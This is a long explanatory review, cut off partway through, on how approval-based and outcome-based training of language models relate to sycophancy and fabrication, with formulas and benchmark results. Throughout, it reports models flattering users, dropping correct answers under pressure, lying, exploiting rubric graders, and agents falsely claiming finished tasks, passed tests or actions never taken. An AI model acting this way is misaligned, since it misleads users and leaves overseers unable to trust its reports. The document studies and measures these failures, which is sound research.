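# Sycophancy and fabrication: whether approval-based and outcome-based training make AI models dishonest in different ways

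## Training on approval and training on outcomes

Sycophancy and fabrication are two ways in which AI language models mislead users. A sycophantic model agrees with users, defers to them or praises them when it should correct them. For example, it might praise a weak business plan or abandon a right answer because the user objected. A model fabricates when it presents invented facts, sources, actions or results as real, for instance by reporting that a program passed its tests when no test was run. Some researchers trace these behaviours to two kinds of training. Training on approval rewards responses that people prefer, and training on outcomes rewards responses whose results pass a check. On this view, training on approval mainly teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear, while training on outcomes mainly teaches it to invent results and claim success.

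### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, and it will continue a page of false statements as fluently as true ones.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant through further stages of training, called post-training. Few companies publish theirs in full. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage, so their recipe is a convenient guide.

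The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to prompts. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts, ranging from questions typed by real users to maths problems written by another language model. Nobody scores the model's own attempts at this stage.

The next stage, preference training, is the approval-based one. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each response a score $r$, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and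 a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, so an algorithm that pushes hard enough will find responses that score well and please nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the common form:

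$$r_t = r_\varphi(q, o_{\le t}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

Here $r_\varphi$ is the reward model's score for an output $o$ to a question $q$. The fraction compares the current model's probability for the next token (a word or part of a word) with the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO because it was simpler and more efficient to experiment with. They built about 354,000 comparisons, many of them synthetic. The approval in approval-based training therefore often comes from a model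 that imitates people's judgments rather than directly from a person.

For the last stage, Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard form of outcome-based training. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. It earns a fixed reward if the result passes the check and nothing otherwise. A test suite can check code.

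The scores of the smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, suggest that training on approval can improve ability as well as manners. DPO, the preference stage, raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat responses, from 12.4% after SFT to 33.5%, and RLVR then added one point. DPO also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 76.2% to 84.3%. RLVR, the stage that checked the maths answers, added less, bringing accuracy to 87.6%. But in the 405-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered the score on the harder MATH benchmark from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR raised it to 67.3%.

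### How a reward changes the model

Many outcome-based training runs turn rewards into changes in the model by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the grader (whatever assigns the reward) scores each of them. The algorithm then compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

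Training makes answers with a positive value more likely and answers with a negative value less likely. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question. Suppose 16 of the 64 are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 64 are right, or all 64 wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because every score equals the average.

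GRPO applies the same value to every token in an answer. If a response uses an invented theorem to reach the right number, GRPO reinforces the theorem along with the number.

The formula doesn't depend on where the scores come from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes GRPO as working with either a standard reward model or a verifiable reward, and the DeepSeek researchers themselves scored their answers with a learned reward model. Approval-based and outcome-based training differ in the grader, but they can use the same algorithm.

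### Grading by rubric

Most of what people ask a model has no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for each prompt. A language model judge scores each response against the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train on such tasks.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. An essential item carried a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counted 0.9. The judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response has earned:

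$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$, and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a middle ground between correctness checks and preference rankings. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one, the formula reduces to RLVR. They also tried a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. That version gave the strongest results overall, but it is much closer to approval, because the reward is again a general impression, though one guided by a checklist. An outsider who knows only that a developer used rubrics therefore can't tell whether the training was closer to correctness checks or to approval.

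A rubric judge can also be vulnerable to both kinds of failure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and lists both sycophancy and self-certification among the biases. In this model, reward hacking (getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading) occurs when training increases the bias term without changing true quality.

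In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge gives credit that stronger models reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, changed only the judge within each field, and had three stronger models mark the responses again. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria newly marked as met early in training and 65% later on. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judge frequently gave credit for claims that the response had never made.

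Even with the better judge, factual correctness was among the qualities that declined. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model from before. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. Their evidence is correlational, but if they are right, training can lead a model to make false statements even when there is no user to please or test to pass.

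### Where the division came from

Two events in April 2025 strongly influenced the idea that approval-based and outcome-based training make models dishonest in different ways. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. It also released o3, a reasoning model that users and outside testers soon caught claiming to have taken actions it hadn't. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the model's lies, though he was using it for most of his queries.

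Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, described o3's behaviour as a new form of over-optimization in *OpenAI's o3*, a post for the newsletter Interconnects. Over-optimization happens when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on fresh ones. Lambert's later course lecture, *Lecture 9*, explains that an over-optimized model has instead improved at what the reward measures, even on fresh examples, but the reward no longer matches the goal.

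Lambert's post divides the history of over-optimization into three eras. In the first, researchers trained simulated robots in brittle environments, and a half-cheetah that was supposed to run learned to cartwheel instead. In the second, RLHF, the reward functions were poor. In the third, RLVR, Lambert claimed that training makes models "super effective and even weirder", because over-optimization now damages their language and their explanations of themselves but not their results.

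Lambert, writing as an outsider, was explicitly guessing about why o3 invented actions. Training may have rewarded successful tool calls, such as requests to a search engine or a code interpreter, and the grader may have sometimes accepted a fake call as real. The model would then quickly learn to repeat the trick. Lambert also wrote that the odd hallucinations "could indicate" that OpenAI had also used language models as judges on a large scale. OpenAI did not settle the matter. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1 on questions about people and called for more research into the cause.

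If the guess is right that language models graded much of o3's work against soft criteria, then the best-known case of fabrication came partly from rubric grading, which falls between approval and hard checks, and not from hard checks alone. That would fit poorly with a strict division in which approval-based training produces sycophancy and outcome-based training produces fabrication.

The post also contains less of the division than its later reputation suggests. The RLHF failure it describes is models producing gibberish by repeating random tokens, and it does not mention sycophancy. Lambert addressed sycophancy on 4 May, after the GPT-4o withdrawal. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) attributes the flattery to over-optimization against a reward that OpenAI had built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, probably through a reward model, and mentions o3's hallucinations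 only in passing. The later lecture calls sycophancy the clearest current case of over-optimization and describes models exploiting graders and test harnesses as the same thing "play[ing] out" in training on verifiable tasks. Lambert thus presents one mechanism that appears in both kinds of training, which is a weaker thesis than two separate kinds of dishonesty.

### The view as four claims

In its full strength, the view that approval and outcomes make models dishonest in different ways comes to four claims:

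1. Approval-based training mainly raises sycophancy.
2. Outcome-based training mainly raises fabrication, above all false claims of success.
3. Sycophancy and fabrication can move independently, so that training can raise or lower one and leave the other where it was.
4. Each behaviour needs its own kind of oversight.

The word "mainly" makes this a claim about proportion, and it fails if preference training raises fabrication about as much as sycophancy. Approval can also reward a confident fabrication, since a rater who does not look up a citation may well like an answer better for having one. The claim of independence is harder to support than the two before it, because two behaviours can have different main causes and still rise together if another factor, such as a general habit of sounding sure, contributes to both.

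The claim about oversight matters most in practice. If it is right, a developer worried about sycophancy should look at who gives the ratings. Lambert's May post quotes John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. A developer worried about fabrication should look at whether the reported work happened. Lambert thought o3's invented actions could be remedied fairly directly, because the system that runs the tools can always confirm whether an action happened, and training can use that record. Neither measure does much about the other problem, because nobody can tell from a log of tool calls that a model praised a bad plan, and an impartial rater who sees only the final message cannot tell whether the tests ran.

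### Why released models cannot settle the question

Comparing a model like GPT-4o with a model like o3 does not separate the effects of approval-based and outcome-based training, because nearly every released model has had both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the GPT-4o update, describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI had therefore also rewarded correct answers in the model that became the standard example of approval-based training going wrong. Developers have good reason to mix rewards. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which verifiable and rubric rewards together outperformed either alone.

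GPT-4o and o3 also differ in many ways besides their rewards. OpenAI trained o3 to search the web and run code while it reasons, and a model that takes many actions has many more chances to misreport one. A higher count of invented actions could be due to those extra chances as much as to what the model learned from grading.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a rare exception to the mixing of approval-based and outcome-based training. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, and used no neural reward model, to avoid reward hacking. For the better-known DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek started with SFT on thousands of long worked solutions and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance but made the text more pleasant for people to read. Approval-based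 training may have indirectly influenced even R1-Zero, since recent web text probably includes a good deal of writing by chatbots trained with RLHF.

A better test is to keep the base model, prompts and algorithm fixed and change only the grader, much as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their judges. Another is to compare successive checkpoints from one recipe, which anyone with enough computing power can do with Tülu 3. But Tülu 3 applies RLVR to a model that has already gone through SFT and DPO, so a change at the final checkpoint shows how outcome rewards affect a model already trained on approval. Outcome rewards could affect a base model quite differently.

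## How to tell sycophancy from fabrication

To compare graders or checkpoints, researchers have to count sycophantic and fabricated responses, and the counts depend on how they define each term. A response can be both, because sycophancy concerns how it relates to the user and fabrication concerns how it relates to the world.

### Kinds of sycophancy

The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. For example, a user says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the model confirms it. A model can also answer correctly and then switch to a wrong answer after the user objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this regressive sycophancy and measures how often it happens.

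A model that gives in easily to one kind of pressure may resist another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched its answer on 32.8% of the usable questions when the user stated a wrong opinion, and on 38.6% when the user objected without giving any content. Mistral-7B-Instruct switched less often after the objection without content than in any other condition, at 10.7%.

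A model can mirror the user's views even on matters of opinion, where there is no right answer to abandon. A model that does this will tell two people with opposing views opposite things about the same policy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures mirroring with an older set of questions, by counting how often a model agrees with users' views on politics, philosophy and language-processing research.

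The remaining kind is flattering users or sparing their feelings. The ELEPHANT benchmark tests for it in advice about personal and moral dilemmas, where a model might endorse bad behaviour or avoid saying anything unwelcome. Flattery is distinct from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement by whether the model adopts the user's position, and praise by how highly it rates the position or the person. A model can call a user's question brilliant and then answer it correctly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are also separable inside the model, so researchers can turn one up or down without changing the other.

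Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with checkable errors, and only one covered unspoken deference to a user's abilities. The experts rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer after pushback was rated highest, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Subtler ways of pleasing the user, such as a deferential tone or leaving out criticism, averaged close to zero. The experts differed so much that a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

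The choice of benchmark affects which models look sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both results could be correct, because the benchmarks measure different behaviours.

### When agreement is a fault

A raw agreement rate is a poor measure of sycophancy because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, using a grader that assesses whether the user's claim is valid before judging the reply. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha) measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions as well as whether it resists wrong ones. A model that never changed its answer would show no regressive sycophancy, but it would also reject users'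 valid corrections.

Sycophancy is harder to identify when the reply concerns feelings. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes broad agreement that deferring on substance is bad, but whether warmth or validation is a fault depends on the context. For example, telling a user that their anger makes sense need not be sycophantic if they are grieving, but may well be if they have just been cruel to a friend. ELEPHANT compares models' answers with people's answers to the same dilemmas, so its scores partly depend on how blunt those people were.

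### Kinds of fabrication

Some fabrications are about the outside world. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs of open problems, found that strong models such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 invented theorem statements and URLs, credited results to the wrong sources, and cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Without a separate citation checker, a high percentage of citations in their research-level proofs had such errors.

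Some false claims concern what the model itself did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with the logs of their sessions. One agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) and gave the request's number. It had inspected an automated test run and read some files, but it had never issued the command that creates a pull request.

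A model can also alter a result by changing a number its work produced or making one up. The same logs contain examples, such as a model claiming to have added 62 new tests after a few edits.

A false success claim is an agent's report that it finished a task or passed a test when it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) detects these claims by comparing the agent's report with the final state of the system, for instance by checking whether a shop's database contains a refund the agent said it issued. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated the task's success, most often by presenting unfinished work as complete.

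### Error, lying and indifference to truth

A false statement can also be an honest mistake. It is dishonest if the model does not believe it or makes it without regard to whether it is true.

Robot experiments show how hard it is to tell the difference from behaviour alone. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a robot arm, then judged from camera images and sensor readings whether they had succeeded. An agent built on Anthropic's Opus wrongly claimed success in 34.2% of its failed attempts, but correctly claimed success in 36 of its 37 successful ones. The imbalance is suspicious because honest misjudgment would probably lead the agent to report more of its successes as failures. But an agent that read blurry images optimistically would produce the same imbalance. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found robots reporting success after making no progress, and concluded that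 its data could not distinguish misjudgment from a habit of ending every attempt with the same report.

One way forward is to find out what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from the model's belief $B$, with the intent that someone should accept $S$ as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

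1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer another figure. In separate conversations, it answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. Yes-or-no facts get two further indirect questions.
2. A language model judge reads the answers and extracts what each one asserts. Vague remarks count as evasion, and inconsistent neutral answers count as having no belief.
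3. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the truth, which gives accuracy.

A model that believes a wrong figure and repeats it under pressure is thus inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues accounted for intent by choosing scenarios where a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, rather than by measuring it.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60 respectively. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and say whether it had told the truth, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

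Those rates are from early 2025, and some later models do much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3% in cases where the model had an identifiable belief, compared with about 45% for the other models it tested.

MASK does not cover omissions, and it does not count a statement as a lie when the model has no consistent belief for the statement to contradict. Many fabrications probably contradict no such belief. A model that invents a page number, for example, may have no belief about the real one.

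Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure that kind of dishonesty. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't keep track. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's belief $p$, the probability it gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question, with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

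$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\cdot\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the model's average beliefs in the statements it asserts and denies, $s$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts.

Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two a probability of 0.1. If it asserts the likely pair and denies the other, the average probabilities of the asserted and denied statements differ by 0.8, $s$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.5, so the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one statement from each pair, the averages are equal and the index is 1. If it asserts only the unlikely pair, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's assertions still depend on what it takes to be true. The sign of the correlation distinguishes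 the liar from the honest model. The index is undefined for a model that asserts everything, even though such a model is highly indifferent to the truth.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study RLHF in a simulated shop, where an assistant answered customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant's private information confirmed the feature, ruled it out or did not mention it. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it did not and 20.9% of cases where the information was missing. After RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, those figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%, and the index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so it seems to have become less inclined to report the truth rather than less able to recognize it.

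These claims are fabrications under the definition used here. The customers wanted the feature but had not said that the product had it, so the assistant was not agreeing with a false belief. Approval-based training can therefore strongly increase fabrication, at least in small models with a reward this crude. We can't tell from this experiment whether it increases sycophancy more, because Liang and colleagues did not measure sycophancy separately before and after training. They treat sycophancy and unverified claims as two subtypes of bullshit.

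### A test for each behaviour

One test for sycophancy is to ask the same question twice, changing only the user's stated view. If the model's claim moves towards that view, the model is deferring to the user. The change must not add new evidence, because a good argument should move the model. Ye and colleagues describe one approach for cases where evidence and opinion arrive together, which is to check whether the model moved further than a perfectly rational reasoner would. Answers also vary by chance, so each version needs several runs.

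The test adapts to other kinds of sycophancy. To test praise, an evaluator can present the user's essay as a stranger's and see whether the model rates it lower. To test advice about a quarrel, the evaluator can tell the story from the other person's side. But a model that praises everyone's essays equally will pass, and detecting that requires an outside standard, such as the marks teachers would give.

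Evaluators can test for fabrication by comparing a claim with the record of what happened. For a citation, the record is the cited work, and for an agent's report, it is the log of the agent's actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a benchmark that makes this comparison. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and checked which files each agent had opened. A single distinctive line from a file was enough to count the file as opened.

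The agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues make no inference about intent. The evidence against each claim was in the agent's context, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation, though an agent might lose track of what it has read during a long session. An invented citation is harder to judge because the library was never in the model's context. The record shows only that the claim is false. Finding out whether the model was dishonest requires something like MASK's neutral questions, such as asking in a fresh conversation whether the paper exists.

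### Proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests whether models produce proofs of false theorems when asked. A language model altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible falsehoods, and a former olympiad medallist checked the results. The paper defines a response as sycophantic if the model fails to notice the flaw and "hallucinates a proof for the false statement", so the definition includes both sycophancy and fabrication. GPT-5 responded this way to 29.0% of the 504 problems, the lowest rate of the ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 to 70.2%.

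Some of these failures must be errors. On the proof problems, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives an even clearer example: OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute a false statement in algebra, but missed the refutation and declared the statement proved. Inability doesn't explain all of the failures, though. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check the problem before attempting it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by about 34 percentage points, so the model could often have found the flaw.

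Deference to the user does not fully explain why models accept false theorems either. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues asked a model to propose a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false one, and then asked it to prove what looked like its own idea. The rates of accepting false theorems rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, when they should have fallen if models accepted them mainly to please the user. However, the user was still asking for a proof, so some pressure to please remained.

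*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to removing it. Three models received true theorems and false variants of them, and the prompt explicitly allowed the models to disprove a statement. All three still did better on the true statements, which suggests a general bias towards accepting anything that reads like a theorem.

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* uses simpler, synthetic school-style word problems whose conditions contradict each other. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, went along with the contradiction in 36.03% of cases. Excluding problems that were too hard for the model raised the figure to 70.24%, so lack of ability cannot explain most of the behaviour the study counts. The study also found that RLHF amplifies the behaviour, and that further training with SimPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses much as DPO does, increases it again.

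If offering a solution to an impossible problem counts as sycophancy, that finding supports the claim that approval-based training mainly raises sycophancy. If it counts as fabrication, approval-based training raised the behaviour that outcome-based training is supposed to cause. The study classifies it as sycophancy, but a contradictory exercise contains no opinion that the user cares about, and the model has to make up steps to reach an answer.

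The two tests can classify individual proofs. An evaluator asks neutrally whether the theorem is true, then asks again in a new conversation as a user who insists that it is. A model that rejects the theorem in the first conversation and supports it with invented steps in the second is both sycophantic and fabricating. If it accepts the theorem both times, the user's view made no difference. The proof is then an error if the model believes its steps, and a fabrication if it made them up to fill a gap.

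### Reports, citations and overselling

If an impatient user wants to hear that the code works and the agent replies that all tests pass, the log shows whether the agent fabricated the claim. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a session in which an agent made this claim after reading the test files and searching them for text, without ever running a test.

Whether the reply is also sycophantic depends on what the user said. Impatience contains no claim for the model to correct, and false claims of completion were common even when Smyth and colleagues wrote neutral requests that expressed no view. So the reply is fabrication alone, even if impatience makes it more likely. It becomes both if the user writes "the tests must be passing by now" and the agent confirms it, when it would otherwise have admitted that it had not run them.

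The clearest overlap between sycophancy and fabrication is an invented citation that supports the user's opinion. Looking up the source reveals the fabrication. To test for sycophancy, an evaluator can repeat the question with the user's opinion reversed. If the model now invents a source for the other side, it is fitting its inventions to the user's opinion, and the response is both. If it cites the same invented paper either way, the response is fabrication that happens to support the user. A model can also be sycophantic without fabricating anything, by citing only the real studies that favour the user's opinion.

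Reasoning can make this overlap harder to see. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that models generally gave less sycophantic final answers when they reasoned first. When models were still sycophantic, though, they sometimes justified the user's preferred answer with faulty logic, miscalculations or one-sided arguments. A grader who checks only whether the final answer changed would record the sycophancy but miss the false reasoning.

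An oversold report can pass both tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and pushed its work to a branch. The pull request the user cared about tracked a different branch, so the work never reached it. The agent wrote "Done", which was false. If it had listed only the merge, the tests and the push, every statement would have been true, but the user would probably still have wrongly concluded that the work was done.

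Liang and colleagues call this paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. In their simulated shop, it became more common after RLHF and harmed customers' choices more than any other form of bullshit they studied. It should be counted separately from fabrication, because nothing in the report is invented, and from sycophancy, unless the user has expressed a view that needed correcting. It may still have the same cause as false success claims if, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests, agents learn to pursue apparent success.

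Counting only explicit false claims can change how models compare. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to open every file in Smyth and colleagues' tasks, it falsely claimed a complete review 73.6% of the time and didn't mention the gap 1.9% of the time. For xAI's Grok-4.6, the figures were 9.8% and 65.9%. Fable 5 made explicit false claims more than seven times as often, but the two models left users with a wrong impression almost equally often, 75.5% of the time for Fable 5 and 75.7% for Grok-4.6.

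### What the overlap does to a count

Responses that are both sycophantic and fabricated raise the totals for both behaviours. If 20 of 100 responses are only sycophantic, 20 only fabricated and 20 both, the rate on a benchmark for either behaviour would be 40%, but 60 responses are misleading, not 80. If a change in training then removed only the 20 that are both, each rate would halve and the two behaviours would appear to have fallen together, although purely sycophantic and purely fabricated responses would be as common as before.

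Comparing scores on BrokenMath with scores on a benchmark of invented citations would be a biased test of whether sycophancy and fabrication can change independently. Invented arguments raise both scores, which would bias the comparison towards finding that the two behaviours change together. Grading every response for both behaviours would avoid this problem, with separate totals for sycophancy alone, fabrication alone, both and neither.

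Until researchers do that, the most useful measurements are those where only one behaviour is possible. A multiple-choice question about politics can show whether a model mirrors the user's views, without giving it a chance to invent a fact. A neutral request to review some files can show whether an agent fabricates, because the request contains no opinion to agree with. If training changes one of these measurements but not the other, the difference cannot be due to responses that are both sycophantic and fabricated.

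## Why approval rewards agreement

Approval-based training makes a model more sycophantic if responses that agree with users score higher than responses that correct them. A short calculation shows how far a slight preference for agreement among raters can move a model. Whether raters have this preference has to be measured, and the results vary considerably between groups of raters.

### How training amplifies a preference

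Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the effect for standard RLHF. They measure the optimization pressure by $k = 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model (usually the one that SFT produced). A weaker penalty lets training push harder towards high scores. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}$$

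Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $Z_k$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. In this idealized picture, training multiplies the probability of each response the model could already give by the exponential of pressure times reward, and creates no new responses.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees with it in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the other 80%, and agreeing responses earn 1 unit more reward. At a pressure of 1, agreeing responses gain a factor of $e$, or about 2.72, relative to corrections. Agreement now has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 against 0.8 for correction, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. At a pressure of 2 the factor is 7.39, and the model agrees about 65% of the time. The result also depends on how often the starting model agreed:

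| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 64.9% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A model that is sure of the answer whatever the user says gives training little to amplify.

In practice, rewards vary among agreeing responses and among corrections. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The general result is then

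$$\Pr_k(A{=}1) - \Pr_0(A{=}1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(A,\, e^{k r}\right)}{Z_k} \approx k\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(A, r)$$

where the covariance runs over the starting model's responses. The approximation holds at low pressure. To first order, agreement therefore grows exactly when it covaries positively with reward, which means that agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections. In the example the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. At a pressure of 0.1 the approximation predicts a rise of 1.6 percentage points, which is almost exactly right. At a pressure of 1 it predicts 36% agreement, somewhat below the true 40%.

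More optimization doesn't always produce more sycophancy, even when the average reward favours it, because at high pressure the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case like this one. Every agreeing response earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5%, perhaps the best written, earn 5, so the average correction earns 0.25. At a pressure of 0.2, agreement rises from 20% to 22%. At a pressure of 1, it falls to about 7.5%, because the few corrections that earn 5 now carry most of the weight.

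The same reasoning applies to best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If a model agrees with the user 20% of the time and every agreeing response outscores every correction, picking the best of four raises agreement to 59%, because a correction wins only when all four responses are corrections. Best-of-N requires no training, so researchers often use it to find out what a reward model would encourage.

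These formulas are not specific to agreement. If invented citations covaried positively with reward, training would increase them in the same way. Whether approval mainly produces sycophancy therefore depends on what raters reward.

### From raters' choices to rewards

The 1-unit gap in the example means that raters choose the agreeing response 73% of the time, by the usual formula for reward models, $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$.

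Shapira and colleagues prove that, when a reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreement earns more reward on average than correction if and only if the average log-odds of raters choosing it over a correction are positive. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still earn less on average. Suppose that for nine in ten agreeing responses, raters choose the response over a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so correction earns slightly more on average.

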